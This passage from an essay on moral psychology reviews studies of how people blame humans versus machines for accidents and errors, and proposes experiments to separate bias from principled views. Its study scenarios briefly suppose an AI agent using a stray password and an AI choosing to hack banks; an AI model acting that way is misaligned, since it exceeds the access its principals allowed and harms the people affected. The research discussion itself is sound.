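Blame also depends on who else was involved. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who watches and can take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver took over and swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. In the first experiment, 786 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death. The table gives the average of these two ratings.

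| Main driver and second driver | Second driver, when only the second erred | Main driver, when both erred | Second driver, when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 81 | 68 | 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver almost equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, the machine got 10 to 15 points less blame if its partner was human than if its partner was another machine. The human got no similar reduction. A second experiment, with 779 people, gave similar results. It also included cars with a single driver, and in those a human and a machine that failed to swerve each got a blame score of 76.

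A third experiment, with 973 people, replaced the mistakes with a choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference between humans and machines disappeared. People therefore seem to blame machines less when human and machine both make mistakes, but not in general. Participants also did not think the machines were less competent than the humans. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would let car makers off too lightly when a human could have intervened.

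Researchers also disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a November study of mock jurors and generative AI, contrasts Awad's result with work by Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. In the three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine.

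Results can also differ between experiments in a single project. Hedrih (2023), in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, describes the Chinese experiments, all conducted with students. In the first, with 195 students, participants rated an AI's decision in the trolley problem as less moral than a human's, whichever choice it made. In the third, with 236 students, the morality ratings did not differ, but participants still blamed the AI more than the human for diverting the trolley. When the only way to save five people was to push someone off a bridge, students judged humans and AI alike.

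Together, these results don't support a fixed correction, such as assuming that people blame machines 20% more than humans. A company that wants to know how people will judge its agent has to ask them about a specific case, describing the agent, its supervisor and the mistake.

### Agents that do office work

Most of this research concerns robots and cars. Language-model agents hold conversations and explain their plans, so people may see more of a mind in them. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more like humans when they think the machines are more able to plan and act. If that carries over to language-model agents, people should give intentions more weight when judging them than when judging a machine such as an excavator.

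The newest experiments suggest that Awad's result also holds in offices. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) asked people about a bank's lending team that had systematically rejected qualified applicants from a legally protected group. People held an employee more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI model than when it was another human, although the tasks were identical. In the credential case, a manager who was supposed to check the agent's work might likewise take most of the blame for missing its use of the password.

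*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* also swapped the roles in its story. In one version, an AI tells a person to make money and the person decides to hack banks. In the other, the person gives the instruction and the AI decides to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, human or AI. In another pair of stories, where whoever carried out the instruction had less freedom to choose, participants blamed the human more than the AI for the same decision.

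That is closer to what Awad and Meier found than to what Hidalgo found, but it doesn't refute Hidalgo. Hidalgo found that people judge machines more harshly than humans mainly in accidents, and hacking a bank is deliberate. A fair test would have a language-model agent and an employee make the same honest mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier.

Researchers have carefully studied AI doctors, but not yet language-model agents that treat patients by themselves. In experiments on end-of-life care with 5,837 participants, whether people judged an AI's decision more harshly than a human doctor's depended on how automated the system was and on the patient's autonomy. When they judged the AI more harshly, it was partly because they thought it was incompetent and partly because it couldn't explain its decisions well.

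### How often a machine may go wrong

The stories above each describe a single incident, so they cannot show what error rate people would tolerate. Someone can blame a driver and a machine equally for one crash and still want machines to crash half as often as people do.

The usual evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it is more accurate than people. Hidalgo and colleagues also cite findings that people lose trust in an algorithm more easily than in a person after seeing a mistake. But we can't infer from this what error rate would have kept their trust. In the British consultation on self-driving vehicles, everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general. This is more direct evidence, but it doesn't include a number for how safe they should be.

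A demand for fewer errors isn't necessarily a double standard. In the earlier example with invented figures, sober and attentive drivers crashed at 0.63 times the average rate. If one of them switches to a vehicle that is exactly as safe as the average driver, her risk rises by a factor of

1 / 0.63 = 1.59

or 59%. She can refuse that vehicle without asking more of machines than of people, because she would also refuse a human chauffeur with an average record.

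The company could separate the two motives with one extra question. It would tell a panel that 12% of office workers use stray passwords, then ask half the panel for the highest rate they would accept from an agent and the other half for the highest from a newly hired worker. If both halves say 4%, people want better conduct from anyone new. If they say 4% for the agent and 10% for the new worker, people want better conduct from machines in particular.

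### A bias to correct

On one reading, any difference in how people judge the human and machine versions of a story is a bias, because the act and the harm are the same. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that people may reject a medical tool for its mistakes even if it makes fewer than doctors do. Suppose doctors at a hospital miss 60 of every 1,000 tumours and the software misses 40, but the public will accept no more than 20. While the hospital waits for better software, its doctors miss 20 more tumours in every 1,000 than the existing software would have. Comparing the software with doctors would make that loss visible. Hidalgo adds that we tend to compare AI with perfection, when we should compare our reaction to it with our reaction to a person who does the same thing with the same result.

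Correcting the bias often wouldn't help the machine, though people who hold this view sometimes assume it always would. If equal mistakes deserve equal blame, people went too easy on the machine in Awad's shared cars. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports an experiment in which the researcher sometimes gave an AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. When people saw an AI's mind as more human-like, they tended to blame the AI more and, if they had to divide the blame, to give its company less. Giving an AI a hobby doesn't make its company less responsible, so this looks like a plain error that benefits developers.

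### A considered view about consent and accountability

The other reading is that the two versions of the story differ in more than whether a person or a machine acts. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, complain to the doctor's employer, and see the doctor lose her licence. When software makes the same decision, the patient may not have agreed to this, may find no one accountable, and may suspect that the hospital bought the software to save on salaries. Someone who objects on these grounds understands the error rate but cares about other things too.

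Some of the evidence fits. The engineers' presence in Chen and Xie's story changed people's verdicts even though it didn't affect the number of deaths, and the shift didn't appear to depend on how much participants knew about AI. That counts against the idea that people object only because they don't understand the technology, although a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. The importance of the patient's autonomy in the end-of-life experiments also fits. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. That division is sensible if developers earn the profits and can prevent the next failure.

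The results are too inconsistent to fit this reading easily. A public with settled views about accountability should not excuse a manufacturer because a human was also in the car. The end-of-life experiments also support both readings, since wanting an explanation is a reason to judge an AI differently, while the belief that the AI is incompetent may be false.

The different standards people apply to humans and machines may reflect considered views in some cases and bias in others. Wanting a human to decide on forced medication looks like a considered view. Punishing a machine more harshly than a person for the same accident looks more like bias, unless people are really blaming a company that could have prevented it.

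### Evidence that would tell them apart

An obvious test is to show people how often agents and office workers do the same thing. One group would judge the agent's use of the password with no background, and another would first learn that agents do this in 4% of jobs and office workers in 12%. Two more groups would judge a worker who did the same thing, one with the figures and one without. If people judge the agent more harshly than the worker only when they haven't seen the figures, a mistaken belief about error rates probably explains the gap. If the gap remains among people who have seen them, it may rest on a principle or on a stubborn dislike of machines, and this test can't distinguish the two.

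A second test would show the same people both versions of the story. Most of the experiments above gave each participant only one, so those participants didn't have to notice or defend a double standard. When Kneer and Skoczen let people compare a lucky and an unlucky driver, most judged them alike. If people who see the worker and the agent side by side still judge them differently, and can say why, they are more likely to stand by the difference.

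Researchers could also change the facts that are supposed to justify the stricter standard. They could tell participants that the customers had agreed to let an agent handle their records, that a named manager would answer for any damage, or that a charity ran the system and made no profit. If people judge the agent just as harshly when all their stated concerns are met, those concerns probably don't explain the harshness.

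These experiments would have to be large. A study would need about 910 people in each group, instead of 250, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5.6-point gap between Chen and Xie's robot and repairman. It would need about eight times as many, or 7,300 per group, to detect that comparative figures had halved such a gap. Researchers would do better to start with a situation where the gap is wide, such as Awad's shared cars, where the machine got about 20 points less blame than the human, on average, when both had erred.

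What a regulator should do about a safer system that the public dislikes depends on why people object to it. If the objection disappears when people see the safety figures, the regulator should publish them. If it disappears only when a company has to compensate the victims, demanding a lower error rate would be the wrong remedy, because the complaint was about who pays.
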